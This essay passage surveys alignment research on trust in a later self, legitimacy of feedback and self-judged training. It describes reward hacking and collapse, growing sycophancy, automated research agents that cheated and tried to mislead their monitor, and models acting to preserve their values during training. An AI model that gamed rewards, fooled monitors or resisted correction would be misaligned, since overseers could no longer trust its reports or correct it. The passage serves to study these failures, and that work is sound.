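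The agent also can't avoid the problem by predicting exactly what its later self will do. If it could predict this, it would have little use for a later self that knows more. The task of trusting a mind whose choices one can't foresee in detail is called Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge.

### Trust in degrees

An agent can more easily trust its later self if it doesn't have to claim that self is always right. An agent that gives X a probability of 0.9, on the supposition that its later self will do so, expects to be wrong one time in ten. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) recounts Armstrong's 2013 observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. Demski has since lost interest in the proof-based approach. He thinks it makes more sense to establish safety properties of a system as a whole than to have the agent prove every action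 safe.

Logical induction, the market of traders betting on mathematical statements, provides one such result. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor brings its present probabilities into line with its own expected later ones. If it knows it is going to settle on 0.9, it moves to about 0.9 in good time. They also prove something closer to trust. In simplified form,

P_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) ≥ p,

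approximately and in the long run.

The exact theorem replaces the sharp test "is the later probability above p?" with a soft one, which rises gradually from 0 to 1 just above p. It does so because some statements refer to their own later probability. For example, let L be "the later probability of L will be below 0.5". If the agent learned that the later probability would be 0.5 or more, it would know that L was false and should give it a probability of 0. An inductor that could see its later probabilities with perfect precision would therefore have to distrust them about L. The soft test gives hardly any weight to later probabilities only just above p, where such statements cause the problem.

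This is an advance on proof, but the later self in the theorem has only kept thinking by the same rules and seen more theorems proved, without anyone editing or persuading it. The inductor is therefore right to move to 0.9 as soon as it foresees 0.9, but the agent with the persuasive advisers would be wrong to do the same.

### A theorem about leaving oneself alone

An agent has to trust its later self's actions as well as its beliefs. Demski and colleagues say an agent trusts its later self if, given the chance to modify that later self, it doesn't prefer to do so.

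Many agents fail this test. Suppose a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, she asks the agent for $10. On tails, she gives it $100, but only if she predicts that it would have paid on heads. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses money, so an agent that acts on what it now knows refuses. Before the toss, though, a policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45, so the same agent would like to rewire itself to pay. An agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, chooses the response it would have wanted to commit to before it saw anything, so it pays and has no need to rewire itself.

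The theory has two versions. UDT 1.1 chooses a whole policy at once, and it is easy to prove that it has no reason to modify itself, provided that agents' rewards depend only on what they do. We can learn little about trust from the proof, because a single calculation makes every choice. UDT 1.0 chooses its response to each observation separately, without knowing what it will choose elsewhere.

An agent's uncertainty about its own other choices can trap it. Suppose the agent presses a red or green button twice, with no memory of the first press. It gets $10 if both presses are green, $5 if both are red, and nothing if they differ. If q is its probability that the other press is red, the expected payoff in dollars is 5q for pressing red and 10(1 − q) for pressing green. It therefore presses red whenever q is above two thirds, even though pressing green twice would earn more. An agent in this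 trap has a reason to modify itself, so any theorem about UDT 1.0 has to exclude such cases.

The main theorem rests on five assumptions. For the assistant, they come to this:

| Assumption | What it means for the assistant |
|---|---|
| Limited self-modification | Rewiring fixes one response to one other observation and can't set off further rewiring |
| Fine-grained fairness | Rewiring is worth the same as pretending to rewire and then giving that response anyway |
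| Knowledge of decision procedure | It is certain that it will choose by the UDT rule, though not of what it will choose |
| Action coordination | It is certain that tomorrow's best action, judged alone, also belongs to the best pair of actions for today and tomorrow |
| Faith in joint argmax | It values "whatever the best-pair calculation picks for tomorrow" at least as highly as the best pair itself |

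Suppose that tonight the assistant could fix what it will do if its owner leaves a note tomorrow. By fairness, rewiring is worth the same as some ordinary action tonight together with the fixed response tomorrow. That pair can't be better than the best pair. By the other assumptions, the assistant expects to do as well as the best pair if it acts well tonight and leaves tomorrow's choice to the UDT rule. Therefore

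E(u | rewire) ≤ max E(u | a),

where a ranges over the actions that leave it as it is. The assistant never needs to know what the note will say or how it will respond. The inequality allows ties, however, so an agent that meets all five assumptions might still rewire itself when it has nothing to lose by its own lights.

Demski and colleagues call their results sketches and acknowledge their weaknesses. They compare faith in joint argmax to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. The proof also needs an agent that can form expectations about its own expectations, a kind of self-reference they don't fully work out. The limit on self-modification is severe, though they suspect any realistic theorem will have some limit, because no agent can observe all the consequences of a permanent change in finite time.

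*Understanding Trust* makes the artificial assumption that self-modifying actions are a separate class whose effects are known and certain. Its 2025 successor, *Communication & Trust*, drops this assumption and lets the agent assign any action some chance of disrupting its computation. For example, the assistant might damage its circuits by leaning over a steaming pot, without intending to change how it thinks. Demski considers this change an incremental improvement.

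Another follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, relaxes the chess-move assumption. If the agent misjudges the value of its future best choice by at most ε, and the other assumptions hold, it never prefers rewiring by more than ε. The manuscript also argues that a suitable learner's average error tends to zero over time, given further conditions on how its choices in different situations are related. Even so, the learner could still make a rare bad decision that can't be undone. The manuscript doesn't appear to have been peer reviewed.

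All of these theorems use one utility function, u, throughout. The assistant trusts tomorrow's self to choose well as judged by tonight's u. The theorems still apply if u rewards asking leading questions, and the assistant will then leave that habit unchanged. *Seeking Collaborators* concedes that work on computational uncertainty might succeed completely and still mostly cover AI systems whose values are fixed in advance. Demski hoped to extend tiling to an AI helping people who are unsure what they value, but the later self may then have a different u, and the agent has to decide whether that u was acquired legitimately.

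### Legitimacy

Demski uses the word "endorsement" for the relation in van Fraassen's formula. Alice endorses Bob's view on a question if she expects that she would adopt it once she learned what it was. Endorsement is an attempt to recognize what Demski calls "legitimacy", the qualities that make reasoning or feedback deserve trust, and it can be mistaken. He compares endorsement and legitimacy to utility and goodness, since any agent has preferences but those preferences may not be good.

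Demski borrows the word "legitimate" partly from politics, where a decision can be legitimate because of how people reached it. *Legitimate Deliberation* lists many possible signs that reasoning is legitimate. For example, the reasoning is valid, and its assumptions are few and leave little room for adjustment. Nobody was aiming at a particular conclusion, or if they were, they argued just as hard for the opposite one. People with a stake in the matter had a chance to object. Demski doubts that a short theory can capture all this, because the simple theories he knows of leave important choices open. Solomonoff induction, for instance, doesn't settle which programming language to measure simplicity in.

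He reached the idea by asking what would happen if an AI obeyed the reflection principle perfectly, endorsing every opinion it would hold after further thought or training. At first this looks like a good way to make it accept correction. The AI would shut down as soon as it foresaw that people would train it to think it should have done so, like the system that stands still before its trainer tells it to. An agent that defers only until it has learned enough would not do this.

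But suppose the assistant foresees that if it wears its owner down, she will train it to believe that A matters and that wearing her down was fine. Because it endorses all its future beliefs, it sees nothing wrong with wearing her down. As in the earlier case where her answer defined the goal, the assistant does better by steering her than by asking her openly. An AI that could seize control of its own training could justify doing so in the same way, since it could afterwards train itself to approve.

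Demski's remedy is selective trust. In symbols, van Fraassen's condition becomes

P_now(X | P_later(X) = r, and the agent reached r legitimately) = r.

If the assistant counts the answer she gives after being worn down as illegitimate, it learns nothing from that answer, so it has no reason to steer her and asks openly. It can still predict that it would end up certain of A, but that prediction describes how pressure affects them both. One commenter on the essay similarly distinguished exploring a dangerous line of thought from letting it influence the rest of the system.

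An agent will often be unsure whether its advisers tracked the truth or merely persuaded it. Suppose four in five groups of advisers track the truth, and these lead the agent to give a claim a probability of 0.9 in 25 per cent of cases. The remaining groups are persuaders, who always lead it to 0.9. If the agent consults one group and ends at 0.9, the group is equally likely to be of either kind, because truth-trackers produce that result in 0.8 × 0.25 = 20 per cent of all cases and persuaders in 0.2 × 1 = 20 per cent. The claim deserves a probability of 0.9 if the group tracks the truth and 0.3 if it persuades, so overall it deserves ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.3 = 0.6. The agent can calculate this only if it kept a record of how it came to its view and can still reason about that record after being persuaded.

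Selective trust might also protect the assistant from the burglar who has its owner's password, but it can lead the assistant to reject the owner's updates too. Suppose one update in 1,000 comes from a burglar, and the assistant's test flags 99 per cent of burglars' updates and 1 per cent of the owner's. Out of 100,000 updates, it will flag 99 from burglars and 999 from the owner. An assistant that rejected everything it flagged would refuse about ten real corrections for each fraudulent one. It would do better to wait and check with her in another way. Demski accepts the case for selective trust, since he requires that the AI trust its trainers to a high degree and that this trust be justified. People who deliberately train false beliefs into a system spoil the process, just as a system does when it manipulates people.

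### What would make the process converge

Nobody can write down a complete account of legitimacy, so the system must start with an approximate one. Demski hopes that a system with a good enough approximation would work with people to improve it. This is again the idea of a basin of attraction, which Christiano had earlier applied to corrigibility. Errors shrink from any starting point within the basin. Demski presents this as an argument that someone still has to make properly.

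A toy model gives the first requirement. Let e be the share of manipulative feedback that the assistant mistakes for legitimate. Suppose each round of work with its trainers corrects half of these mistakes, but the bad feedback it has accepted teaches it new ones, in proportion to e²:

e_next = 0.5e + e².

If e starts at 0.4, it falls to 0.36, 0.31 and 0.25, and continues towards zero. If it starts at 0.6, it rises to 0.66, 0.77 and 0.97. The boundary is at 0.5, and two assistants that start on either side of it might look much alike at first. The equation is invented, and nobody has measured anything like it for a real system. To rely on the basin, developers would need evidence of where its boundary is.

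They would also need a good way to measure e. An assistant that recognises 19 out of 20 ways of pressuring its owner has an error of only 0.05, but it may well find the twentieth if it searches for the plan that brings the most favourable feedback. Demski acknowledges that missing a few methods of manipulation could be catastrophic. He answers that the measure must guarantee that no system counted as close to legitimate can go disastrously wrong. He hopes results from learning theory could help by making a system cautious wherever different generalisations of its training disagree, though this would not help in cases where they all agree and are all mistaken.

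Steady improvement isn't enough either. One commenter wanted legitimacy to increase with every step of reasoning. A system that starts at 0.6, on a scale where 1 is full legitimacy, could meet that condition by gaining 0.1, then 0.05, then half the previous gain each time, but it would never get past 0.8. The corrections have to keep pace with the remaining errors, including errors in the part of the system that looks for errors.

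The objection that seems hardest to answer came from another commenter, who argued that people's ideas of legitimacy conflict. The owner partly thinks her considered answers should count most, but she also distrusts the answers she gives after a long discussion. Two systems that start from these different ideas might each correct themselves carefully, grow more consistent, and converge on different standards. The commenter advised continuing to make choices that seem legitimate at the time, while accepting that a slightly different start could have led elsewhere. That may be good enough for many purposes, since even fair courts can reach different verdicts on a hard case. But if different starts can lead to different standards, convergence alone can't show that a system has found the right one.

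Demski's current research replaces the single self-correcting system with two. According to *Abram Demski*, a profile from MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers, one logical inductor represents human scientific and philosophical progress, the other represents the progress of AI, and the question is when one should trust the other. This at least provides a second point of view, but the human side would still have to recognise good reasoning in a system that may think of things people haven't.

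### Coherent extrapolated volition

Demski offers legitimacy as an alternative to coherent extrapolated volition, or perhaps a variation on it. Coherent extrapolated volition is a goal Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 for a very powerful AI. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together and were more like the people they wish to be. It would act only where those extrapolated wishes agree.

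An AI could predict what people would conclude if they finished thinking, and act on that prediction now. This would extend van Fraassen's reflection principle to a future that never happens. The principle supports this if the imagined thinking is legitimate and the prediction is accurate.

The result then depends on how the AI imagines the owner's thinking. If she would settle on A or B depending on the order in which she heard the arguments, what she would want "if she knew more" is undefined until someone chooses an order. It helps if the AI tries many orders and acts only on the wishes she would hold in all of them, such as her wish not to be deceived. But someone still has to decide which orders and arguments are allowed, how much agreement is enough, and whose wishes to extrapolate. A commenter on *Legitimate Deliberation* thought that legitimacy is part of what it means to extrapolate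 someone's volition. That seems right, and it implies that the AI needs a decent grasp of legitimacy before it starts extrapolating.

Yudkowsky intended the extrapolation as a first procedure, which people's extrapolated wishes could replace with a better one. This leaves more room for revision than a fixed list of values would. But the first procedure's output determines what replaces it. If the procedure goes wrong in a way that its output supports, people outside the calculation may have no chance to object.

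### Protecting moral inquiry

In August 2026 the AI researcher Beren Millidge proposed that an advanced AI should leave moral inquiry to people and maintain the conditions in which it can continue, stepping in mainly when something threatens them. The AI would neither obey a particular person nor pursue a final account of the good. Millidge compares this to flying a rocket to Mars. No initial thrust could be exact enough to get it there, so the rocket has to measure and correct its course on the way. But in morality nobody knows the destination, so the AI's job is to keep the inquiry from ending early.

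Inside those limits, the AI spreads its credence over many moral views and changes it as little as the evidence requires. If p_i is its present probability for view i, it picks new probabilities q_i that minimise

Σ q_i × log(q_i / p_i)

while satisfying whatever the new evidence demands. Suppose it gives three views probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a new argument warrants raising the third to 0.4. The other two fall to 0.375 and 0.225, keeping their ratio of five to three, because the argument had no bearing on it. In this simple case the rule gives the same result as a Jeffrey update.

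The mathematics doesn't specify what counts as moral evidence. Millidge includes expressed preferences, signs of suffering, thought experiments and past changes in ethics, but leaves open what they are evidence for. A capable AI could steer the outcome by choosing which arguments people hear, much as the assistant could by choosing its questions. Millidge therefore wants independent checks on where moral evidence comes from, a record of every update and the option of reversing it. He also wants a ban on manipulating people, but enforcing it requires some account of what manipulation is, which is again Demski's problem.

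An AI that gives some probability to each of several moral views still needs a way to combine them. Suppose a view with 99 per cent of the probability scores an act at +1, and a view with 1 per cent scores it at −1,000. The expected score is 0.99 − 10 = −9.01, so the unlikely view determines the result simply because its score is so large. Millidge suggests putting all views on a common scale, penalising needlessly complicated ones and perhaps giving minority views a limited number of vetoes. Each of these is a judgement about fairness between moral views, and someone has to make it before the AI acts.

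The limits include avoiding irreversible choices, keeping decisions open to inspection, preventing any one agent from dominating the rest, and leaving room for experiments that look unpromising. They also guarantee basic rights to every being that already counts morally. Millidge admits that these limits have moral content, but claims that people with very different views could accept them more easily than a complete theory of the good. That is plausible for most of the list, but less clear for the rule against removing beings from the group that counts morally. If people or their AI systems mistakenly included some kind of software in that group, the rule would make the mistake hard to undo.

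His plan would allow changes even to the deepest rules, but only with very strong evidence and through a slow process, and no evaluator would have complete authority over itself. These requirements are strict because a rule that is easy to repeal gives little protection against a persuasive AI. He accepts that detailed values are brittle and may preserve an error permanently, while looser ones can drift, through a series of individually acceptable changes, to something that people today would not recognise as good.

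## What happens when language models judge their own training?

Demski's and Millidge's proposals are mostly theoretical, but language models already judge some of the answers they learn from. A language model first learns to predict text. Its developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on selected examples or with a reward, and someone has to decide which answers to reward. Human raters are slow and expensive, and they may be unable to judge work beyond their own ability, so researchers have tried letting the model decide.

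### How a model can supply its own training signal

Constitutional AI, a training method Anthropic introduced in 2022, starts with a list of principles written by people. The model answers a request, criticises its answer using one of the principles, and revises it. The revised answers become training data. In a second stage, a model compares pairs of answers using the same principles, and its choices help determine the reward. Neither stage evaluates the principles themselves.

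Developers usually train a separate model to predict which answers people prefer, freeze it, and use its scores as the reward. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, wanted the judge to improve too, so they gave both jobs to one model, Llama 2 70B. They first trained it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to score an answer. Each later round had four steps:

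1. A separate model, which never changes, writes new requests.
2. The current model writes four answers to each request.
3. The same model scores each answer out of 5, using fixed instructions that reward qualities such as relevance and clarity.
4. Training makes the model more likely to give answers like its highest-scoring one and less likely to give answers like its lowest-scoring one.

The retrained model then judges the answers in the next round. After one round, GPT-4 rated the new model's answers better in 55.5 per cent of comparisons and the old model's better in 11.7 per cent, and the rest were ties. A second round brought a similar gain. The model's judgements also came to agree more closely with human rankings. But it improved little at mathematics and logical reasoning, and Yuan and colleagues concluded that the method mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has.

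*Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, also from 2024, added a step in which the model evaluates its own judgements, according to *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025). This step is another level in Demski's regress, and nothing judges the evaluations it produces.

| Method | What the model judges | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI | Its answers | The principles |
| Self-rewarding | Its answers, with a judge that changes each round | The scoring instructions, the human examples and the model that writes requests |
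| Meta-rewarding | Its answers and its scores for them | The instructions for judging the scores |

If the scoring instructions gave too much credit for sounding expert, a self-rewarding model could keep getting better at applying them, and no later round of training would correct them.

### Training on majority votes

Mathematics is a good way to test whether a model judges itself accurately, because researchers can hide the right answers from the model and still use them to check its judgement. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B write 32 solutions to each problem and counted the most common final answer as correct. Each solution earned a reward of 1 if it agreed with that answer and 0 if it didn't.

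At its best, the model roughly doubled its original accuracy on competition problems from outside the training set. On two of the three training sets, it did about as well as a model trained on the true answers. On the third, DAPO, which has 17,398 harder problems, it reached about 75 per cent of the other model's final performance. Its performance peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while the model trained on true answers kept improving.

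During the collapse, the reward rose while accuracy fell. The model ended up writing nearly random text followed by nearly the same final answer to every problem. This behaviour earns the highest possible reward. If 20 of the 32 solutions agree on the right answer, the average reward is 20/32, or about 0.63. If all 32 give the answer "1", the average is 1, and the model can repeat this on every problem without solving any of them. Early in training, the most common answer is often right, so rewarding agreement also rewards accuracy. With enough training on hard problems, the model learns to make its answers agree without solving the problems, because that is easier.

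*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) reports the same rise and fall with five self-generated rewards. One was majority voting, and the other four rewarded the model for being confident. The team ran most of the experiments on a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base. They tried many training settings, and even the most stable led to collapse after about 1,000 steps. The rewards failed in different ways. One multiplied the probabilities of all the words in an answer, so each extra word lowered the reward, and the model became too brief. Two others averaged the model's certainty over the whole answer, and the model learned to repeat itself.

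They also proved a theorem about majority voting. Let p be the probability that the model gives the majority answer to a problem. Training that fully optimised the reward would change this to

p′ = p × e^(1/β) / [p × e^(1/β) + (1 − p)],

where β is a measure of how strongly training keeps the model close to its previous behaviour. If e^(1/β) is 2, each round doubles the odds of the majority answer, so a probability of 0.4 becomes 0.57, then 0.73, then 0.84. The calculation is the same whether the answer is right or wrong. Real training steps go only part of the way, and the theorem assumes that the majority answer never changes. When He and colleagues trained the model on 25 problems separately, using one of the confidence rewards, its main answer switched between right and wrong on only three of them. On the other 22, it became surer of what it already believed.

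Collapse came much sooner for some models than for others. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), He and colleagues found that majority voting stayed stable only when a model specialised in mathematics was trained on mathematical problems. Even that model collapsed after about 200 steps when it was trained with a confidence reward. Models that took longer to collapse also tended to gain more from later training on true answers, so the time to collapse gives some indication of how good a model's starting beliefs are. The study did not include models that score open-ended answers from written instructions, so its results don't show that Yuan and colleagues' method would collapse the same way.

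### Why wrong votes can cancel out

A model trained on its own majority answers can learn to solve problems that the majority had got wrong. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) trained a model on majority votes and tested it on 134 hard problems that it never trained on. The majority answer was wrong on 66 of these at the start. After 20 training steps, it was right on 13 of the 66, about three times as many as chance variation in the votes would produce. It is hard to see how this could happen if training only made the model surer of its majority answers.

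Their explanation is that each training step adds up the changes from a whole batch of problems. In a batch of practical size, a problem's own label accounts for less than 1 per cent of the change in the model's answer to that problem. Suppose that in a batch of 256, each of the 205 right labels moves the model one unit forward, and each of the 51 wrong labels moves it one unit sideways. The right labels then move the model 205 units forward in total. The wrong labels move it 51 units sideways if they all push in the same direction, but only about 7 units (√51) if their directions are unrelated.

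Wilson and colleagues tested this by reversing some true labels, either at random or by a rule based on answer length. They then estimated how closely the average training update matched the one from true labels. A value of 1 means the two updates point in the same direction, and a negative value means training moves the model away from the truth.

| Labels reversed | At random | By answer length |
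|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Majority votes behaved like the random errors, with estimates close to 1 on all five models. Sampling error can push an estimate slightly above 1. Rewards that favoured one kind of answer on every problem, such as confident answers, gave estimates measurably below 1.

So if an assistant occasionally misheard its owner, those errors would mostly cancel out in training, but errors from taking her polite praise as sincere would add up.

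Even in mathematics, errors do not fully cancel. Wilson and colleagues found that 20 steps of training on majority votes raised the accuracy of the model's own majority answer from 74.7 to 77.2 per cent on a standard test of 500 problems, while training on true answers raised it to 84.5 per cent. Doubling the batch did not close the gap at the step where they checked. Over the nine steps in which they tracked errors, the errors built up slightly faster than unrelated ones would. These runs were far shorter than the ones that collapsed, so the two sets of results are compatible.

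### Ways to prevent collapse

The easiest remedy is to stop training before accuracy collapses. Shafayat and colleagues found that accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test, so true answers for 1 per cent of the training problems were enough to show when to stop. They could also delay the collapse by training only on the easiest third of the problems. Choosing the problems on which the votes agreed most also delayed the collapse, and it required no true answers.

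Small training sets help too. In experiments by He and colleagues, training on 128 problems or fewer stayed stable for 600 steps, while training on 512 or more led to collapse. Accuracy on other tests improved even when the model trained on 32 problems for which nearly all the majority answers were wrong. The researchers hypothesize that a model trained on so few problems settles on an answer to each without changing its general behaviour much.

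A more fundamental change is to freeze the judge. Shafayat and colleagues had the original model vote once on every problem, then used those votes as labels for the whole of training. The run was more stable than with fresh votes and reached about the same accuracy. Wilson and colleagues, however, report that labels from a frozen model were nearly as accurate as fresh ones but gave the new model far less of the improvement that true labels would. Both findings may hold, because Wilson and colleagues used a different model and measured individual updates rather than accuracy over a long run. Together they suggest that old labels can't drift with the model but become less useful to it as it changes, a trade-off much like the one between a frozen standard and a circular one.

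He and colleagues put most hope in checks outside the model, such as running a program or sending a proof to a proof checker. They also had models check their own work on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Checking a solution is much easier than finding one. The reward became less accurate around training step 200, as the model began to exploit its own checking, but then recovered, and the model kept improving at the puzzle. *RLSR* (2025) also reports that self-judging came close to formal verification on Countdown and on integration problems.

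No calculation like this can check whether the household assistant's owner cares more about A or B.

### When the shared error is flattery

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) deliberately gave 108 models bad habits, then tested how self-training changed their behaviour. They tried seven ways of making a model agree with itself, including one in which the model scored its own answers. The training generally reduced reward hacking and emergent misalignment, in which narrow training, for example on risky financial advice, leads a model to behave badly in many other areas. But it generally increased sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. None of the methods reduced sycophancy in more than 42 per cent of runs.

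The sycophantic models had learned from conversations in which a user correctly stated the greatest common divisor of two numbers and the model confirmed it. They then confirmed wrong answers too. Africa and Mani argue that pressure to be consistent tends to remove habits that disappear when the wording changes and strengthen those that remain.

When a method picks the highest-scoring of several answers, the outcome provably depends on which answers score well. Suppose the household assistant flatters its owner in 30 per cent of its answers and always scores flattery above honesty. If it writes three answers and trains on the one it scores highest, it will train on flattery 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent, of the time. If it always scored flattery lower, the figure would be 0.3³, or about 3 per cent. In practice, much of the drop in the less stable habits came from training the models on their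 own outputs without any selection, though selecting and refining answers contributed to the growth in sycophancy.

### Researchers that cannot set their own marks

Automated researchers can also train models against a standard they don't control. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built agents from Claude Opus 4.8 and asked them to reduce ten known faults in smaller models, including sycophancy, deception and privacy violations. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method, describe it in a short paper before seeing any results, and train the target model for about half an hour. It could see the scores of all the methods tried so far and build on the best.

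People had chosen three to five public tests for each fault. A method's score on each test was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores, which is zero if any score is zero. A method that closed half the gap on two tests and none of it on a third would therefore score 0, not the 33 per cent that an ordinary average would give. A method also failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

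The agents had no direct way to alter this measure. They handed over a trained model, and a separate program tested it. They never saw the test questions. Their instructions didn't mention an additional hidden test, and the operating system blocked their access to its data. Before each training run, a monitor read the code and rejected methods that used test data or copied answers from a stronger model.

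For all ten faults, the top method on the public tests also beat the untrained model on the hidden test. The methods Chen and colleagues picked for further checks worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Models trained with them also did better than untrained models in almost all comparisons under Petri, an automated tool that tries to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation. On the seven faults for which experienced human researchers submitted ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human one. The comparison was uneven because the humans had up to eight hours and a single attempt, while each winning automated method was the best of roughly 150.

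Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts (2.4 per cent). In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score. In others, agents copied the format of the tests into their training data or tried to mislead the monitor. None of the 39 became a reported result. But Opus 4.8 also powered the monitor that approved the code and the review that confirmed the cheating, so the count leaves out any trick that the agents and their monitors both failed to recognise as cheating.

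In a separate early trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours choosing training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a stronger model. The resulting model scored 65 per cent on a Petri audit of the ten faults, compared with 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the model's score on this kind of audit, so the 65 per cent is weaker evidence than the results of the hidden tests in the main experiment.

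The frozen standard in the main experiment worked well because people already knew what the faults looked like. Chen and colleagues point out that their agents would have no target if a fault had no test. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a worse possibility, in which developers are confident that they have aligned the next model when they haven't. This could happen because much alignment research has no clear measure of success, and agents and people may overlook the same errors in it.

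### Asking an earlier version for consent

*Consent-Based RL*, a proposal from 2026, would have a model judge each piece of experience before learning from it. Its example is a delivery driver whose training rewards speed. While trying out different actions, the driver cuts across the kerb, hits pedestrians and arrives early. Ordinary reinforcement learning would then make the driver more likely to do this again, whatever the driver thought of it. The proposal adds a veto:

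1. Developers save a copy, or checkpoint, of a model that they consider well aligned.
2. The model in training attempts tasks, and the system records each attempt as a trajectory, the full sequence of what happened and what the model did.
3. The saved copy reads each trajectory and decides whether training may use it.
4. Developers save more checkpoints as training continues, and these judge trajectories as well.
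5. If two checkpoints disagree, a person examines the trajectory and looks for whatever changed the model's opinion between them.

A commenter observed that this is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning with an extra reward term that is 0 if the saved copy approves and minus infinity if it doesn't. The first copy never changes, so it is another frozen standard. But it covers much more than a formula does, because it can reject running people over even if nobody thought to forbid it.

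Commenters worried that the model would learn to satisfy the judge instead of behaving well. One thought a delivery robot would have little chance to do this, since its training wouldn't teach it to write persuasive messages, but that a language model would be far better at it. Even a very good judge doesn't remove the danger. Suppose training produces a million trajectories, 5 per cent of which are harmful, and the judge catches 99.9 per cent of the harmful ones. It still approves 50. If those 50 have something in common that the judge overlooks, these shared errors don't cancel out, and the next million trajectories will contain more of them.

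The proposal itself raises the problem of missing concepts. The driver may come to understand that a certain box has a person inside, while the saved copy sees only a box and approves of hitting it. A later checkpoint can help if it has learned about the person but hasn't yet learned to accept hitting the box, but there may be no such checkpoint. The proposal predicts that an aligned model would keep disapproving of what training had taught it to do, so the checkpoints would still disagree. Its only support for this is an analogy to the many smokers who disapprove of smoking. Another suggestion is to train the saved copy to predict what happens in the new environment, so that it learns the concepts without the rewards. But this training also changes the saved copy, so someone has to check that its values have stayed the same.

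Some language models have acted to preserve their values during training, so a veto might protect bad values as easily as good ones. The proposal reports no experiment, and one commenter wanted to see something like it tried. It does suggest a test that developers could run now. A judge would predict which traits a set of trajectories would reinforce, and the developers would then train a model on the set to check the prediction.

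### Have models already learned what "good" means?

Consent-based training has to start with a model that has a decent idea of what is good. In *Dialogue*, a 2026 exchange with a sceptic, the AI safety researcher known as davidad argues that leading models now have one. He believes that goodness is a natural abstraction, a concept that capable minds tend to reach because it fits how things are. In his view, models came to grasp it between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and earlier models only mirrored human values. He thinks this happened because the most efficient way to become capable is to learn nearly all human concepts and then find more coherent versions of them.

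Such a concept would be a promising answer to the problem of the frozen standard, because a model could use it to find mistakes in what people had taught it. Davidad compares models to a student who understands calculus. The student still gets exam questions wrong, but makes different mistakes from a student who has only memorised rules, and improves with practice.

The sceptic replied that neither people nor models have found any such concept, and that human moral judgement fails badly outside familiar situations. The sceptic added that models give contradictory moral answers depending on how someone asks, and often deceive their users. Davidad agreed that models deceive people and said they don't reliably act on the concept, partly because the instructions that companies place before a conversation are so adversarial. It is reasonable to distinguish having the concept from acting on it,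 since people also fail to do what they know is right. But this makes it harder to test whether models have the concept, because bad behaviour no longer counts strongly against it.

Davidad's own evidence comes mostly from conversation. He regained confidence in the idea over a year of discussing it with models. He thinks question-and-answer tests can't measure a model's grasp of goodness, but that someone with more than a thousand hours of experience can get a good sense of a new model in about two hours. The sceptic objected that long conversations also change the person, and that models tend to amplify what a user brings to them. The findings on sycophancy strengthen this objection, because a model might impress davidad either by understanding goodness or by being good at agreeing with him.

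The work of Chen and colleagues supports a more modest version of the claim. Their agents were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model, and 74 per cent of their methods built training data from the target model's own outputs. This was often enough to make the target more honest or less sycophantic. So even small models seem to have learned from human text much of what people count as better behaviour, and training can bring it out. But people chose the tests that determined which behaviour was better. The results don't show that a model could use its own concept of good to find and correct mistakes in those tests, as well as meet their standard.

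### Endorsing a constitution

Anthropic asks its Claude models to do something close to this. In January 2026 it published a constitution that sets out the values it wants them to have, and it also uses the document in training. The constitution gives reasons for most of its guidance, and Anthropic hopes that Claude will examine these values and endorse them as its own. Anthropic also promises to seek Claude's feedback on major decisions that affect it and to work with Claude on revising the norms.

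The constitution says that training on the document shapes Claude's endorsement of it, so Anthropic doesn't treat that endorsement as strong evidence that the document is right. Suppose a company wrote two constitutions, one with a serious moral mistake, and trained a copy of the same model on each. If each copy endorsed its own constitution, the endorsements would not help the company tell which document contained the mistake.

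Disagreement can be more informative than agreement, because it has persisted despite training that pushed the other way. Anthropic says it wants to hear about any disagreement and that its decisions could change as a result. But a model may object because of how someone phrased the question or a quirk from another part of its training, so an objection is a reason to reread the document, not proof of an error in it. Developers could plant a known mistake in a test version of the document and see whether a model trained on it objects.

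In the constitution, Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight even where Claude disagrees, because training may have given it mistaken values without anyone noticing, including Claude. Anthropic therefore doesn't rely on Claude's endorsement for safety.
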